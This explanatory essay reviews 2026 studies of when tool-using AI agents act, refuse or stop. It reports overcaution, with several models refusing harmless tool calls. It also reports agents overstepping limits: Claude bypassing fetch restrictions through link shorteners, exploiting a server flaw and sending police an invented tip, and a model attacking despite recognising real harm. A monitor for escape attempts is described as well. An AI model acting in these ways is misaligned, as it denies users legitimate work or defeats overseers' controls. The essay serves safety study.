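In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven fairly small language models a tool that fetches a web page. Harmful requests asked a model to use a particular page for one of 296 harmful purposes, while harmless requests asked it to summarise the same page. They then fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of these examples involved a tool.

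| Model | Harmful requests that led to a tool call | Harmless requests that led to a tool call | After training on written refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 100% | Harmful 28.4%, harmless at least 94.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 99.7% | Harmful 29.7%, harmless at least 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 100% | Harmful 50.7%, harmless at least 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 100% | Fewer harmful calls, harmless 80.7% |
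| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 100% | Stopped calling the tool for harmless requests |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 95.3% | Stopped calling the tool for harmless requests |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.3% | Produced repeated fragments of tool calls |

The first three models became safer with little apparent loss of usefulness, since they still made between 94.9% and 99.0% of harmless calls. But the difference between those rates matters in longer tasks. If a task needed ten such calls and the errors were independent, an agent would finish it 90% of the time at the higher rate and 59% at the lower one. Llama-3.2-3B, which made 80.7% of harmless calls, would finish it 12% of the time.

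Granite and Mistral-7B seem to have learned to freeze. However, the training used only plain text, so it may instead have damaged their ability to call tools. Qwen2.5's garbled output suggests this kind of damage. Training the same models on only the 80 harmless examples would help test this. If they still stopped calling the tool, the refusals could not be the cause. Each model was also trained only once, and a different random seed might have changed which of them failed.

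The summaries are an imperfect test of harmlessness because the researchers chose pages that supported the harmful behaviour, so a model may have a good reason to decline to summarise them. A second set of requests partly avoids this problem by asking for help with protection, education, fact-checking or countering harmful messages on the same topics. Before the extra training, six of the models called the tool for at least 99.7% of these requests, but Mistral-7B did so for only 33.4%.

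Despite its reluctance to call the tool, Mistral-7B responded harmfully to 67.2% of harmful requests, counting answers with and without the tool. This was a higher rate than four of the other models. When it made no call in response to a harmful request, it still gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. An evaluation based only on tool calls would miss these answers and rate Mistral-7B the most cautious model in the group.

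Nawal and colleagues also tested which part of a harmful request makes a model hold back. They replaced the topic or the requested action with neutral wording, or removed details such as "step by step". Neutralising the action raised the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for neutralising the topic and 7 for removing the details. This suggests that these models respond more to what the user wants done than to the subject, which is encouraging for people who work on sensitive topics. But the rewording also changed how natural and specific the requests were, so part of the effect may come from surface cues.

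The other paper, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on its own set of 2,304 prompts about work in finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmless. The tools could transfer money, retrieve patient records or change a student's grade. Llama-3.1-70B called a tool for 83% of harmless requests, and Command-R7B for only 40%. Some of the missing calls may have been reasonable, because a model could sometimes answer in text. But Command-R7B's much lower rate on the same prompts suggests that it often held back unnecessarily.

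Command-R7B's low rate of tool use also explains much of its good safety score. It took unsafe actions in response to 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models. But it called a tool for only 11% of those requests, so all of its actions were unsafe.

### What a separate screen adds

Gupta and colleagues scored tool calls with 20 fixed rules, such as one that detects a missing approval ticket and another that detects private data in an outgoing message. The rules did not block anything, but their results give some idea of how often a blocking screen would stop harmless work. Depending on the model, the rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of the harmless runs. If a screen wrongly stopped an agent at those rates at each of 50 steps, with independent errors, the agent would finish 49% of harmless tasks at the lower rate and 18% at the higher.

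That calculation may be too pessimistic, because some of the alarms were probably correct. An agent can break a rule while carrying out a harmless request, for instance by leaving out an approval number that the form requires. Blocking that one call and telling the agent what is missing would be better than letting the call through or ending the task.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a learned classifier that Anthropic uses in its own tests to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe aggressively or escape a testing environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Every false alarm therefore stops a task midway, unless the person alerted can resume it. Because the classifier has a narrow purpose, it should rarely interfere with an agent that only orders linen. An agent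 that tests the hospital's network for weaknesses would be much more exposed to false alarms, because its ordinary work resembles the behavior the classifier is meant to detect.

Screening through instructions takes fewer resources. Nawal and colleagues tried a safety warning in the system prompt, a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, and both together. These measures cut harmful calls by an average of 14.2 percentage points across the six models with complete results. With both in place, models still called the tool for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

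### Caution in chat and caution in action

Developers have far more data on refusals in chat than on stops by agents, so it would be convenient if the first predicted the second. Gupta and colleagues tested this for harmful requests. They gave each model matching requests with and without tools, then counted how often it took an unsafe action on a request that it had refused in chat:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe actions with tools, all harmful requests | Unsafe actions with tools, requests refused in chat |
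|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command-R7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

How often a model refused requests in chat was a poor guide to how often it took unsafe actions or carried out harmless tasks. Llama and Qwen refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen took unsafe actions nearly twice as often. Llama refused more harmful requests in chat than Command-R7B did, yet it called tools for twice as many harmless requests.

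Part of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts for the tool tests named specific tools and the chat prompts did not. But models can also refuse a request in writing and still act on it. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the tool calls that models made for harmful requests, so the user would see the model decline after it had already fetched the page.

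*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect in larger models. The researchers tested 11 models that accept images, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on harmful requests such as how to pick the pocket of a person in a photograph. The tools could zoom in, label objects, read text and run code on the image. All 11 models refused less often with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. The harm came from the models' answers, since the tools only examined the picture.

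Models that had made more tool calls were less likely to refuse. This is weak evidence that the calls caused the difference, because an early refusal would also reduce the number of calls. In a better test, the researchers showed the model the original request and image again just before its final answer. This reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average, which supports their theory that the model loses track of the harmful request as tool results accumulate. If so, an agent may become less cautious during a long task, and its false alarms would come mostly near the start. Repeating the request might also make models stop more harmless tasks, but the three benchmarks contain only harmful requests, so they cannot measure this.

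Caution in chat and caution in tool use are still connected. The three successful training runs in *Before Retrieval Begins* reduced harmful tool calls even though the models were trained only on written refusals. Gupta and colleagues also strengthened the internal signal associated with refusal while a model was using tools. Eliminating nearly all unsafe calls required a signal so strong that the model also stopped making harmless calls or its output deteriorated. Strengthening a general tendency to refuse had much the same effect as inflating a safety critic's estimates of danger everywhere.

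### When an agent should stop

An agent sometimes has to leave a task unfinished, even if the user's goal is harmless. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. The code requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*.

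Stopping at a restriction is a sensible default because an agent often can't tell why the restriction exists. A spending cap at a hospital may be left over from last year's budget, or it may be the hospital's main protection against fraud. An agent that treats caps as obstacles will bypass both kinds.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of agents that should have stopped. In some cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In others, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests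 after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that in one case Claude sent the police an invented tip.

A test that measured only task completion could reward some of these workarounds, because an agent that fetches a blocked page through a shortened link may finish a task that it might not finish if it respected the block. If developers train agents to finish more tasks without also scoring rule violations, they may reduce justified stops along with unnecessary ones.

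Recognising danger does not guarantee that an agent will stop. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. In some cases the models tried to stop the task. In one test, the researchers edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm had become more likely, but it attacked anyway. A more accurate danger estimate would not have been enough to stop the model, because it did not act on the estimate it already had.

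Stopping at a restriction is too cautious only if the agent had a permitted way to finish the task. Suppose the linen order exceeds the spending cap. The agent could ask the manager to approve the full amount, so giving up without asking would be too cautious. Splitting the purchase into two smaller orders would not be cautious enough, because it would defeat the purpose of the cap.

### Pricing a wrongful stop

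Where no explicit rule applies, a designer can use the same kind of cut-off as for a chat model's refusals. Let h be the probability that continuing would do harm, C the cost of that harm, and T the cost of stopping a harmless task. The agent should continue when

h < T/(T + C)

If a wrongful stop costs a hospital 50 dollars in staff time and a harmful action would cost it 5,000 dollars, the agent should stop only when the probability of harm is above about 1%.

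The probability h has to cover the rest of the task, because real dangers add up over many steps just as false alarms do. Suppose the agent instead applies the 1% cut-off to each step separately, and each of its 50 steps has an independent 0.9% chance of doing harm. Every step passes, but the agent does harm in 36% of its tasks. To keep the total risk below 1%, the average risk per step has to stay below about 0.02%.

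The cost of stopping can also change during the task. Refusing at the start might cost only 5 dollars, because the manager can easily place the order another way. Stopping after the old delivery is cancelled might cost 200. The cut-offs are then 0.1% at the start and 3.8% midway, so the agent should need stronger evidence of danger to stop midway. T should include only the damage that stopping would do, not the effort already spent. A designer can keep T low by having the agent book the new delivery before it cancels the old one and save its progress so that someone else can take over.

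As a third option, the agent can ask the user. If an interruption costs 1 dollar and the user always answers correctly, asking is cheapest whenever h is between 0.02% and 98%. But if the user mistakenly approves half of all harmful actions, asking costs 1 + h × 0.5 × 5,000 dollars on average. Asking is then cheapest only when h is between 0.04% and 1.9%, and above that range the agent should stop. An agent that asks too many needless questions may cause these mistaken approvals by teaching its user to approve everything.

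The same costs can show whether a screen is worth having. Let p be the share of tasks in which the agent would otherwise do harm, d the share of those tasks that the screen stops, and F the share of harmless tasks that it stops by mistake. The screen pays for itself when

p × d × C > (1 − p) × F × T

Suppose a safety screen stops 90% of harmful tasks, and completing a harmful task is 100 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. With a 2% false-alarm rate per step, the screen also stops 64% of harmless 50-step tasks, so it is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise do harm in more than about one task in 140. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per step lowers that threshold to about one task in 1,800, which makes it reasonable to screen agents that are already fairly safe.

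These calculations require a value for C, which is hard to estimate when an action could harm many people or when nobody would notice the harm for months. They also require an unbiased estimate of h, but an agent close to finishing its task may be a poor judge of whether the last obstacle matters. A designer therefore has good reason to forbid some actions outright, whatever the agent estimates.
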